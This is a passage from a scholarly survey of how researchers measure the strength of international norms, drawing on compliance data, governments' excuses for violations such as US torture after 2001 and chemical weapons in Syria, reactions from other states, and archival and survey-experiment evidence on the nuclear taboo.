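Monitoring may become stricter because the norm has grown more demanding, so that monitors classify more acts as abuse. Recorded compliance could then stay flat while the norm strengthens, because governments would be behaving better while being held to a higher standard.

### Obeying the law and breaking the norm

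A government can also comply with a law while defeating the purpose of the norm behind it. Zoltán Búzás, a political scientist who studies the norm of racial equality, calls this *evasion*. In his account, laws never match norms exactly. A government under pressure from prejudiced voters at home and from critics abroad may look for a policy that discriminates in practice but is technically legal.

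No law in the Czech Republic assigned pupils to schools by race, but schools used psychological tests, with the parents' formal consent, to place very large numbers of Roma children in special schools meant for pupils with mental disabilities. In 2006 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's Grand Chamber reversed the decision the following year and found discrimination. A researcher who coded legal compliance from the judgments would have scored the same conduct as compliant in 2006 and as a violation in 2007.

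Researchers also have to choose whether to measure compliance with the law or with the norm. The torture convention excludes pain that arises from lawful sanctions, and states disagree about whether this covers corporal punishment under Islamic law. Hathaway sided with the states that impose such punishments and did not count the punishments as torture. This is defensible as a measure of compliance with the treaty, but someone studying a norm against inflicting severe pain on prisoners would want to count a flogging whether or not a statute authorized it.

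A government can also violate a treaty without violating the norm behind it. Hathaway cites a survey from 2000 in which 71 percent of the parties to UN human rights treaties were late with required reports. A government that treats its prisoners decently but misses a reporting deadline has violated the treaty, but few people would say it had violated the norm against torture. Counting late reports together with acts of torture would make that norm look weaker than it is.

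### Is falling compliance a sign that a norm is dying?

Percy and Sandholtz argue that compliance is a misleading test of a norm's survival. They examine four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, which are the bans on mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the requirement to declare war formally. They find that each norm changed, was replaced by another or lost its relevance, but did not simply vanish. Compliance fluctuates, and a norm that seems to be in decline may reappear decades later in a modified form. They attribute this resilience to the larger structures of norms to which each one belongs. For example, a government that wants to abandon the norm against torture must also deal with norms about fair trials and the treatment of prisoners.

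Declarations of war show why a low compliance rate can mislead. States have fought many wars since 1945 and formally declared very few of them, so the rate is close to zero. But the UN Charter prohibits most uses of force and requires a state that fights in self-defense to report this to the Security Council. States may have stopped declaring war because these newer rules serve much of the same purpose, but the compliance rate would be just as low if states rejected any limit on going to war.

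Violations can make a norm clearer. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* describes how European human rights institutions developed a legal definition of torture in the 1960s and 1970s while judging the conduct of Greece and the United Kingdom.

There is still a good case for keeping compliance as a test. Percy and Sandholtz use "die" to mean "cease to exist in any form", so a norm could restrain almost no one and still count as alive. Researchers and governments usually want to know whether a norm still affects decisions, which requires looking at behavior. If no amount of violation could count against a norm, the claim that norms are resilient would also be very hard to disprove.

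A challenge to a norm may also appear first in states' behavior. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, find in six case studies that states contest norms through non-compliance when the norms are not embedded in a system of international negotiations. Without a forum for proposing an amendment, a state that dislikes a norm may break it instead. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, suggest that norms can also weaken through challenges "at the edges" rather than direct ones. A government testing a norm's limits in this way has no reason to announce it, so speeches and treaty records might not reveal the challenge until it is well advanced.

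In earlier work, Panke and Petersohn proposed that a norm degenerates when non-compliance becomes the rule rather than the exception. But Simmons and Jo agree with Richard Price that no numerical threshold of state practice can settle whether a norm is established. As with counts of a norm's supporters, the direction of change in the compliance rate is more informative than its level, provided that the denominator and the monitors' standards have not changed. If violations rise from two to six because a war has raised the number of opportunities to violate the norm from 40 to 120, the compliance rate is still 95 percent. A fall in the rate would be more worrying if it included violations by states whose circumstances had not changed, or if other governments did not object to the violations.

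Sometimes a norm's compliance rate can no longer be measured because states rarely have a reason to violate it. In 1930 the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting passengers and crew to safety. Germany and the United States ignored this rule on a huge scale during the Second World War. Since 1945 hardly any state has fought a war in which sinking merchant ships by submarine would have been useful, so the decades without such attacks don't show whether the norm has recovered.

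## Justifications for violations and reactions to them

A compliance rate doesn't distinguish a government that hides its violation from one that boasts about it, although the two probably have very different attitudes to the norm. Researchers tell such cases apart by looking at how governments explain their violations and how other governments react.

### Why an excuse can count in a norm's favor

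The best-known statement of this idea is in paragraph 186 of *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaraguan waters in early 1984 and had attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The court had to decide whether customary law prohibited the use of force, given how often states used it. It reasoned that a rule can exist without perfect compliance, and that a state that seems to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it confirms the rule, even if the defense is a bad one.

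The United States argued that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbors defend themselves against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument but found it revealing, because the United States had relied only on the established law of self-defense and had not claimed a new right to intervene on behalf of another country's opposition. Nicaragua, which openly sympathized with the opposition in El Salvador, had not claimed such a right either. The United States also did not claim that states could respond collectively with force to anything less than an armed attack, and the court treated this omission as a sign of what the United States believed the law to be.

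Finnemore and Sikkink's example of American land mines in Korea relies on the same reasoning. In 1997 the Clinton administration asked the states negotiating the mine ban to exempt the Korean Peninsula, where it said mines protected South Korea and American troops from a sudden invasion by the North. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. But by asking for an exception for one place, the administration implied that laying mines needed a special reason. The December 2025 policy drops that limit and lets American forces use mines anywhere in the world. This change is better evidence that American acceptance of the norm has weakened than the mines in Korea, which Washington was already defending in the 1990s.

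When a government offers an excuse for violating a norm, the excuse is fairly good evidence that the norm is strong, but weaker evidence that the government accepts it. A norm's strength depends on collective expectations, and a government that privately thinks the norm is foolish still has reason to offer an excuse if it expects other governments to object.

### From concealment to no explanation

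Suppose a government's artillery hits a hospital, which the laws of war protect unless the enemy is using it to fight. The government could respond in at least six ways.

| Response | What the government does or says | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | It classifies the order and hides the evidence | It expects others to condemn the attack if they find out |
| Denial of the facts | "Those weren't our shells" | It concedes that shelling the hospital would have been wrong |
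| Claimed exception | "Enemy troops were firing from the roof" | It accepts the norm but says that special conditions applied |
| Reinterpretation | "A first-aid post isn't a hospital" | It accepts the norm in general but wants it to cover less |
| Open rejection | "Hospitals are fair targets" | It does not think the norm should hold |
| No explanation | It ignores the accusation | It recognizes no such norm, or doesn't care what its accusers think |

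The responses are roughly in order of how much deference they show to the norm. Reinterpretation is usually more of a threat than a claimed exception because every other state can use the new reading too. When the United States recognized Kosovo's independence from Serbia in 2008, its ambassador to the UN called the case unique and said that Washington would never accept it as a precedent. He was trying to leave the norm of territorial integrity intact for everyone else. (Russia replied that there was "nothing so special about Kosovo".)

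The order does not suit every norm. The ban on torture allows no exceptions, even in an emergency, so a government that says it tortured a prisoner to stop an imminent attack is rejecting a central part of the norm. A government that similarly says it used force in self-defense would not be rejecting the norm against aggression.

Open rejection is also rarer than disagreement. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, expects states to make the best case they can, which usually means citing norms that others already accept. In autumn 2002, for example, the Bush administration claimed a right of preventive self-defense against Iraq. After France and several other governments objected, the administration kept its plan to invade but switched to the more conventional argument that an existing Security Council resolution justified the war.

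A government's choice of response also depends on how much the public knows. Once photographs of a violation have leaked, the government can't conceal it and will find it difficult to deny, so it may claim an exception instead, even though its view of the norm hasn't changed. A researcher comparing two governments' excuses should check that both governments faced similar evidence.

In *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, Dixon (2017) studies the responses in the middle of this range. *Rhetorical adaptation* means using a norm's own content to resist pressure to comply or to make a violation look less serious. Dixon names four types: norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signaling. Judging by the names, a government can ignore a norm, describe events in terms that avoid it, argue about what it covers, or profess support for it.

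Dixon studies how Turkey has described the Armenian genocide since the Second World War and finds a sequence of these adaptations over six decades. A long case like this is especially useful because the event and the accused state stay the same, so something else must explain changes in the excuse. The norm against genocide may have grown stronger, but Turkey's government also faced changing domestic politics and varying foreign pressure, either of which could have led it to revise its account.

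### Splitting an argument into frame and claim

Classifying one government's excuse does not show whether anyone else accepted it. Stimmer's method covers both sides of a dispute by dividing each argument into a *frame*, the norm a government invokes, and a *claim*, the action it says should follow. For example, a government might argue that because international law prohibits torture (frame), another state must stop waterboarding prisoners (claim). The argument also needs *grounds*, the facts to which the norm applies. Here, the grounds are that the other state is waterboarding prisoners. Stimmer takes these categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of argument.

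The researcher then records whether the governments that matter agree on the frame, the claim, both or neither.

| | Agreement on the frame | Disagreement on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the claim** | Norm clarification | Norm neglect |
| **Disagreement on the claim** | Norm recognition | Norm impasse |

*Norm clarification* can favor either the state accused of a violation or its critics. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the victim of an armed attack could use force in self-defense against a state only if that state was substantially involved in the attack. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986 and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 after terrorist attacks, other governments disputed its claims of self-defense. After September 11, 2001, most governments openly or tacitly accepted the same kind of argument for using force against Afghanistan,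 whose Taliban rulers were sheltering al-Qaeda, and the previously unsuccessful justification became part of the norm. By contrast, when the French foreign minister invoked the responsibility to protect in 2008 to justify delivering cyclone relief to Myanmar without its government's consent, he won little support, even from his own president.

In *norm recognition*, governments agree on which norm applies but not on what to do about it. After a long dispute, the Security Council accepted that terrorism suspects on its sanctions list have some right to due process. The Council thinks an independent ombudsperson is enough to protect this right, but the European Court of Justice wants judges to review the cases.

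In *norm neglect*, governments agree on an action without agreeing on the reason for it. When the Security Council authorized a no-fly zone over Libya in 2011, China reaffirmed its commitment to sovereignty and spoke of special circumstances, and both China and Russia cited requests from regional organizations. These justifications made it easy for them to treat Libya as an exception when Syria came up.

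In a *norm impasse*, the parties disagree on both. In the dispute over Kosovo, Russia insists on Serbia's territorial integrity and rejects Kosovo's statehood, while the United States calls Kosovo a special case and recognizes it.

Stimmer argues that agreeing on the frame matters more in the long run than agreeing on the claim, because it limits what governments can later argue. In 2002 the United States wanted to exempt its peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court everywhere, and cited Article 98 of the court's statute. Other Security Council members replied that Article 16 applied instead, which allows only one-year deferrals. The United States accepted Article 16 but said that the exemption should renew automatically. The others then used the history of the negotiations to show that Article 16 did not allow this. Because the United States had accepted Article 16 as the frame,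 it could no longer defend its claim to automatic renewal, and it settled for one year.

How each outcome affects a norm's strength depends on where the dispute started. Norm recognition strengthens a norm after an impasse, but weakens it if governments had previously agreed on both the norm and the action.

One weakness of Stimmer's method is that it treats abstention in the Security Council as agreement. Russia and China therefore count as agreeing to the Libyan no-fly zone, although neither voted for it. This follows the Council's rules, under which only a negative vote by a permanent member blocks a decision. But it may make the consensus look firmer than it was, and Russia soon complained that the intervention had gone beyond what the Council approved.

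### Chemical weapons in Syria

In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at Syrian government forces in response to a chemical attack. President Trump said there was no dispute that Syria had used banned weapons. Officials from NATO and the European Union agreed that the chemical attack required a response. Russia condemned the American strikes as aggression against a sovereign state.

Under Stimmer's scheme, this dispute is an impasse because the United States invoked the ban on chemical weapons, Russia invoked sovereignty, and they disagreed about the strikes. But Russia did not defend the use of chemical weapons and instead accused the Americans of disregarding the facts. President Putin first attributed the attack to Syrian rebels, and a year later he questioned whether it had happened. The two accounts contradict each other, but he did not challenge the ban in either. Stimmer concludes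 that the dispute damaged the norm less than an ordinary impasse would have, because Russia might have accepted both the frame and the claim if it had accepted the American version of events.

That last step is doubtful. Even if Russia had admitted that its ally was responsible, it would probably have opposed American missile strikes on Syria. Russia's position also went beyond uncertainty about the facts. In late 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the international investigation that had found the Syrian government responsible for the attack. The veto suggests that Russia wanted to protect the Syrian government from the findings, and it would have had less reason to do so if nobody cared about the ban.

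The Syrian case is good evidence that governments still expected each other to condemn chemical weapons, but much weaker evidence that the norm restrained anyone who could rely on a powerful ally to deny the facts. A second round of accusations and American strikes followed in 2018, and the same governments took the same sides.

### Validity and application contestation

Researchers often classify disputes over a norm as application contestation or validity contestation. "Was this building a hospital?" is a dispute about application, and "Why should armies spare hospitals?" is one about validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) examined how the two kinds affect a norm's robustness in *Things We Lost in the Fire*. Their definitions have changed somewhat over the years.

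In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues compared six cases. Four are contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute that underlies the International Criminal Court, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The other two are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy commerce. They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers contested their validity, but stayed robust when challengers contested only their application, as long as the dispute did not become permanent.

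In the contemporary cases, challengers went from disputing how a norm was applied to disputing its validity because they thought international institutions were using unfair procedures. This would fit the complaint of several African governments that the International Criminal Court singled out Africans. In the historical cases, the shift depended on how powerful the challengers were. If the contemporary finding is right, defenders of a norm should take procedural complaints seriously while the challengers still accept the norm.

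The hardest part is coding the statements. For the responsibility to protect, Zimmermann and colleagues coded a statement as validity contestation if it gave another norm priority, and as application contestation if it objected to a measure such as force or sanctions. Under this scheme, a government that says "sovereignty comes first here" would be contesting the norm's validity, and one that says "sanctions won't work here" would be contesting its application. But the first government might still support intervention in a worse case, and the second might oppose every proposed measure.

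Stimmer mainly objects that researchers have to decide what a norm's core is before they can say whether someone has attacked it. Deitelhoff, Zimmermann and their coauthors acknowledge that the distinction is "muddy" in practice. They try to avoid imposing their own views by defining the core as what states considered central when they created the norm. Stimmer replies that this fixes the core at the norm's creation, although states keep developing the norm's meaning as they apply it.

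In individual disputes the two approaches largely overlap, since Stimmer equates validity contestation with disagreement on the frame and application contestation with disagreement on the claim. They differ more on the consequences. Panke and Petersohn found that narrowing a norm's scope weakens it, because states then share a commitment in fewer situations. Stimmer agrees that this can happen but adds that a narrower norm may attract more support. For example, a ban that covers ten situations and is backed by 60 states is not obviously stronger than one that covers seven and is backed by 150.

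### American torture after 2001

American officials used most of the responses in the table between 2001 and 2009. They first concealed the CIA's prisons and the legal memos that redefined torture. After journalists obtained some of the memos in 2004, the Justice Department withdrew the most notorious one. The administration continued to deny the accusations, and in late 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". President Bush acknowledged the secret prisons in September 2006. Officials later admitted that the CIA had waterboarded prisoners but argued that this had been legal. In January 2009 President Obama closed the program and repudiated the legal opinions behind it.

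The administration moved from concealment to denial and then toward open reinterpretation, but leaks forced many of these moves, so the shift may not mean that the norm was weakening in Washington. The officials who defended waterboarding in public in 2008 may have respected the norm no less than those who hid it in 2002.

Scholars have put the same conduct in three different categories. Earlier research cited by Schmidt and Sikkink treats it as a dispute about the norm's content and practice, not its validity. Schmidt and Sikkink call it "covert validity contestation" because the memos justified exceptions to a norm that allows none. Stimmer calls it "covert exceptionalism", in which a government publicly affirms a norm while hiding actions that don't fit it. Stimmer's category explains well why Bush's assurances that the United States did not torture never specified what interrogators could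 do to a prisoner.

Whether the case supports the finding of Zimmermann and colleagues depends on how the dispute is classified. The norm against torture mostly survived outside the United States and its partners in the program. This fits the finding if American officials were contesting only the norm's application, but it looks like a counterexample if they were contesting its validity. The finding could still hold if validity contestation weakens a norm only when enough critical states join in. In that case, the number of states joining in, and not just the type of dispute, would explain the result.

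Ryder McKeown is more pessimistic and argues that the norm regressed. Duck of Minerva quotes McKeown's description of the Bush administration as a "counter-normative entrepreneur" that used the land mine campaign's tactics in reverse. The campaigners had persuaded governments to see a military weapon as a humanitarian problem, while the administration presented the treatment of prisoners, a humanitarian question, as a matter of national security.

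Comparing the Bush administration to norm entrepreneurs is helpful for the later years, when Bush publicly argued that harsh interrogation had prevented attacks. The comparison fits the early years poorly because norm entrepreneurs want publicity and the administration was then trying to avoid it. According to the blog post, McKeown's account also needs better evidence about cause and effect. Fear after the September 11 attacks could have produced both the interrogation policy and the public's greater tolerance of torture, without the first causing the second.

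### How other governments react

The most direct way to tell whether a violation has weakened a norm is to look at *third-party reactions*, the responses of states that were neither the violator nor the victim. Schmidt and Sikkink include both verbal reactions, such as condemnation, and material sanctions, such as ending cooperation. If the United States had undermined the norm against torture, they would expect other governments to have ignored or applauded its violations.

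One study looked for reactions in 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained, most of them written between 2004 and 2008. The cables describe private conversations, in which diplomats have less reason to perform for an audience. But the collection contains nothing classified as top secret, and some embassies appear in it much more than others.

Several allies objected in ways that had practical consequences for themselves or the United States. Concern that Dutch soldiers might capture someone who would end up at Guantánamo Bay held up a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Finland's parliament delayed an extradition treaty with the United States until 2007. Britain began requiring the American embassy to ask permission for intelligence flights through the country, so it could check whether it risked complicity in something unlawful.

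Other governments used American conduct to excuse their own. According to a European official in 2004, Sudan had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. After an attempted coup in the Comoros in 2014, its government described its treatment of detainees as "enhanced interrogation techniques". Yet Schmidt and Sikkink found no government that praised torture or declared the norm dead. In a UN debate in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba all argued that the United States had no standing to criticize them because of its own record, an argument that works only if torture is wrong.

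Criticism from allies is usually more informative than criticism from rivals. Stimmer (2025), in *Persistence of Alternate Endings*, explains that governments have more to lose by quarreling with their friends, so they are less likely to do it without a good reason. Suppose rivals would criticize 90 percent of violations if they held the norm, and 80 percent of similar acts if they didn't. Their criticism would then be only slightly more likely if they held the norm. If the figures for allies were 50 and 5 percent, their criticism would be ten times as likely if they held it.

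Stimmer also argues that allies' criticism has more influence on the violator. One example is President Obama's 2013 decision not to bomb Syria for using chemical weapons, made after the British Parliament voted against taking part. But it is hard to know how much the British vote mattered, because Obama also faced opposition in Congress, and Russia soon helped arrange a deal under which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

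In their work on how norms disappear, Panke and Petersohn draw attention to violations that nobody punishes. Other governments may conclude that they too can break the norm with little risk of punishment. Suppose governments estimate this risk from past cases, and five of the ten violations so far were punished. A government that would gain 18 units from a violation and lose 40 if punished will comply, because its expected loss is 20. After two more violations go unpunished, the estimated risk falls from 50 percent to 42 percent and the expected loss to about 17, so this government violates the norm as well. If it also escapes punishment, the expected loss falls to about 15, and a government that would gain only 16 may then violate the norm too.

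The torture case only partly fits this account. Congress gave American officials retroactive immunity, and no foreign government imposed heavy sanctions, yet the rise in abuse appears to have been limited to the states that had helped the CIA. Before 2001, their average torture scores had not differed significantly from those of other states. These states had the closest view of the United States getting away with torture, and they may have concluded, as Panke and Petersohn would expect, that they could too. But working with the CIA could also have changed their police and intelligence services directly. Elsewhere, condemnation may have been enough to keep the norm in place.

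### Habit, hypocrisy and silence

Foreign ministries employ lawyers to find a justification for almost anything. If they would produce one whether or not anyone objected, the existence of an excuse reveals little. How specific the excuse is reveals more. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, it wrote to the Security Council citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda and the kinds of targets it was striking. Other governments could check each of these points. The statement that "the United States does not torture" gave them much less to check.

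The effort a government puts into justifying its conduct is another sign that an excuse is more than routine. In early 2006 the American government set up a group of experts from several agencies to travel the world defending its treatment of detainees. It would have had little reason to do this if it thought foreign audiences didn't care.

This indicator is still useful when the governments condemning a violation are hypocritical. Syria's government condemned the United States for torture while torturing people itself. Its condemnation is no evidence that it accepted the norm, but it is some evidence that other governments did, because hypocrites choose standards that they expect their audience to share. Counting such statements as support from the states that make them would be misleading, since the governments that condemned American torture include several of the world's worst offenders.

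Silence is harder to interpret because, like a low count of speeches, it can mean either that people take the norm for granted or that no norm exists. Silence after a known violation is more worrying, since it suggests that other governments are indifferent, afraid of the violator or involved themselves.

Stimmer treats silence as indecision while several interpretations of a norm are still competing. Once one interpretation is about to prevail, silence counts as tacit approval, because governments that disagree have a strong incentive to object before that interpretation becomes a precedent. The cables show how this rule can mislead. Dutch officials raised Guantánamo at every bilateral discussion of human rights between August 2002 and August 2003, with little effect. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings with Americans. A researcher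 who looked only at those meetings might have concluded that Europe had come to accept the American position. Poland and Romania were hosting secret prisons, which gave them a different reason to keep quiet.

When nobody is violating a norm, researchers can study reactions to proposals to violate it. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and members of the national security establishment published an open letter opposing him. By the time Schmidt and Sikkink wrote their article, his administration had drafted an order to revive Bush-era policies but had not put any torture policy into effect. The letter showed that many security professionals still held the norm, but Trump won anyway, so openly rejecting it did not disqualify a candidate with American voters.

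## Archives, surveys and experiments on internalization

Reactions can reveal a norm only if somebody breaks it or proposes to. When officials have fully internalized a norm, the forbidden option never comes up, so public records contain little trace of the norm at work. For example, nobody asks a president to rule out enslaving prisoners of war. In 2026 President Trump did rule out using nuclear weapons against Iran, according to a headline in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). His statement is some evidence for a norm against using them, but it also suggests that the option was under discussion.

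Nuclear non-use is the standard case for studying internalization. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, but states have had too few good opportunities to use them for that record alone to show why they have not. Researchers have therefore studied the private papers of officials who could have used the weapons, and have run experiments on ordinary citizens.

### Looking for a taboo in the archives

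In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that a norm helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as a belief about using them, not as the fact that nobody does. She looked for that belief in declassified documents, memoirs and interviews on four wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf in 1991. The enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in any of these wars, so ordinary deterrence can't explain the restraint.

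To separate the taboo from military considerations, Tannenwald set out what each explanation predicts about private discussions. If only material factors mattered, officials would talk about escalation, targets and the supply of bombs, without mentioning a taboo or asking whether using the bomb was wrong. If a taboo mattered, the records should contain what she calls "taboo talk". Some officials might treat other people's abhorrence of the bomb as a political disadvantage of using it, which she calls an instrumental effect. Others might reject its use as wrong in itself, which she calls a substantive effect and takes as a sign of a more robust norm. When the norm is most robust, officials take the taboo for granted and no longer state it.

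She also tracks the *burden of proof*, meaning which side in a discussion has to justify itself.

| War | Who had to justify themselves | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Officials with doubts about using the bomb | Most leaders assumed they would use it as soon as it was ready |
| Korea, 1950–1953 | Increasingly, those who wanted to use it | President Eisenhower and his secretary of state discussed how to get rid of the "tabu" |
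| Vietnam, 1960s | Anyone who wanted even to study the option | A 1967 memo listed low-yield nuclear weapons last of seven measures and called the idea "virtually unthinkable" |
| Persian Gulf, 1991 | Advocates of use, whom others dismissed as crazy | President Bush decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons |

Some of the best evidence comes from officials who resented the norm. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower said that the taboo on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that given world opinion "we could not use an A-bomb". Neither man had any reason to invent a constraint he disliked. They were also speaking privately to their own advisers, so they were probably not bluffing to frighten the Soviet Union. But that May the council still approved a plan to attack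 China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. The Chinese accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether the norm would have prevented the attack. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and gained time.

### Was the bomb simply not useful?

An official may ignore nuclear weapons because they wouldn't help, so Tannenwald looks for cases in which they would have. During the Korean War, some of President Truman's advisers considered bombing a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force dropped its largest conventional bomb on the dam but barely marked the surface, and its chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would work. Truman refused to use one. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later judged that low-yield nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields in Vietnam, possibly with fewer deaths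 than the war caused.

Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came close to running an experiment on internalization. In 1965 he described to State Department planners several imaginary weapons in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so that the target would experience only conventional effects. The planners unanimously opposed them, even a version in which the explosion would occur in the United States, although Cohen had removed most of the usual practical objections. However, this account comes from Cohen himself, a frustrated advocate writing years later, and the planners may have feared that any nuclear explosion would lead to escalation.

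The evidence from Korea about the bomb's usefulness is harder to interpret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said there were few good targets. A Johns Hopkins University research group working with the American Far East Command found many in 1951 but reported that American forces were poorly prepared to attack them. Tannenwald points out that officers who favored using the bomb tended to see targets while those who opposed it did not, and that Truman's reluctance had delayed preparations. This is plausible, but if a lack of targets or training can itself be an effect of the taboo, hardly any material obstacle could count against her theory. To avoid this problem, a researcher would need dated evidence that the reluctance came before these obstacles.

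Tannenwald found that top officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons during the Gulf War. A Pentagon official told her that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". A realist would reply that the United States was winning without them. Tannenwald answers that anyone who says this already assumes that nuclear weapons belong in a separate category of last resort. Her answer is only partly convincing, because a general might prefer conventional bombs to avoid contaminating ground his own troops have to cross.

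Missing documents don't prove that nobody considered an option. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the secretary of defense, "Let's not even think about nukes." But according to his memoirs, he then had a small team study nuclear strikes. The team found that badly damaging a single Iraqi division would take a considerable number of weapons, and Powell had the analysis destroyed. Without the memoir, historians might have mistaken the gap in the files for evidence that the option was unthinkable, when Powell's team had studied it and found a practical objection.

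### A taboo or a tradition?

Other scholars accept that leaders feel restrained but deny that a taboo is the cause. The political scientist T. V. Paul describes the non-use of nuclear weapons as a *tradition*, which leaders uphold because breaking it would hurt their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. In a 2005 article, Tannenwald describes how rationalists could explain the restraint similarly, by arguing that nuclear weapons are so destructive, and defense against them so hopeless, that a convention against using them is plainly in states' interest.

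If leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons only out of prudence, a large enough benefit should overcome that restraint, whereas a taboo should keep them from weighing costs and benefits at all. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from public statements, because a government that thinks nuclear use is wrong will usually also say that it is dangerous.

One way to distinguish internalized restraint from fear of public reaction is to ask whether a leader would have used the bomb if nobody could find out. In 1969 President Nixon's aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used tactical nuclear weapons secretly. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy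 and Johnson, insisted in 1997 that he had opposed using nuclear weapons because it would have been wrong, and that world opinion had nothing to do with it. Tannenwald doubts that opinion played no part, given how much it affected other decisions about the war. McNamara was also speaking thirty years later, and may have remembered his motives as more principled than they were.

If the norm was close to internalized among Johnson's advisers, and a year or two later mattered to Nixon only because breaking it would hurt him politically, then particular officials had internalized it rather than the American state. A change of president could therefore undo much of the norm's progress through its life cycle.

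### What Americans say in experiments

Since 2013, researchers have used survey experiments to test whether ordinary citizens hold the taboo. They randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of a story, so any large difference in the answers should come from the detail that changed.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. When both were equally likely to work, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. Support for the nuclear strike rose steeply as the conventional strike became less reliable. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* reports that 77 percent would approve of a nuclear strike that was twice as likely to succeed. In another version, the nuclear strike was still twice as likely to succeed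 but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike. In that case, 39 percent still preferred the nuclear strike and 52 percent would have approved of it afterwards.

The first result shows that people do have some aversion to nuclear weapons. But the aversion gives way when nuclear weapons offer a military advantage, which shouldn't happen with a taboo. Press and colleagues also found that opponents of nuclear use seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that might lead to attacks on America or its allies, which is the reasoning behind a prudential tradition.

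Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's 1945 choice with a scenario in which Iran attacks the United States. The president can either continue a ground war that will kill 20,000 American troops or bomb an Iranian city to end it. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that about 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. Just over 59 percent would support a president who ordered a strike.

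The article's abstract describes a majority willing to kill millions, but in the case of the larger strike, most respondents did not prefer the strike, although most would have approved of it after the event. Approval partly reflects deference to a president at war. It is still relevant because it shows how voters might react to a violation, which most of these respondents would not have condemned.

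The experiment also included a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians. War on the Rocks notes that respondents favored this over the ground war too. The norm against deliberately killing civilians therefore looks as weak as the norm against nuclear weapons, and a researcher who tested only nuclear strikes could not have distinguished between the two norms.

### Finding each person's price

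*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, run in September and October 2024 with 2,957 American adults from the survey platform Prolific. The researchers varied how many American troops the ground war would kill. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8 percent when the story didn't mention troop deaths to 50 percent when 40,000 troops would die. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

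These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people could hold a taboo. Suppose that anyone who would use the bomb to save a few troops would also use it to save more. Then about 14 percent would support the smaller strike even if no troops were expected to die, another 36 percent would support it only if expected troop deaths reached some number up to 40,000, and the remaining 50 percent would refuse even at 40,000. So at most half of these respondents treated nuclear use as out of the question. The true share is probably lower, because some of them would refuse to kill 100,000 civilians with any weapon and others feared escalation or retaliation.

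In the second part of the study, all respondents could choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Of the roughly 900 who had initially chosen the ground war over the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people, 169 now chose the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000. These 169 had first chosen the ground war because of the number of deaths, rather than because they refused to use nuclear weapons.

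Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5 percent against 20.6). The researchers also scored everyone on eight attitudes that they associated with punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. Among the most punitive respondents, the party gap almost disappeared, with support at about 47 percent in both parties. This suggests that many people base their answers on a general attitude to punishment rather than on any rule about nuclear weapons.

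Support was lower than in the 2017 study and didn't exceed 50 percent even with twice as many troops at risk. But the new sample consisted of paid volunteers, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and the two studies may have recruited quite different people, so the lower support doesn't show that the norm had grown stronger.

### Other countries and officials

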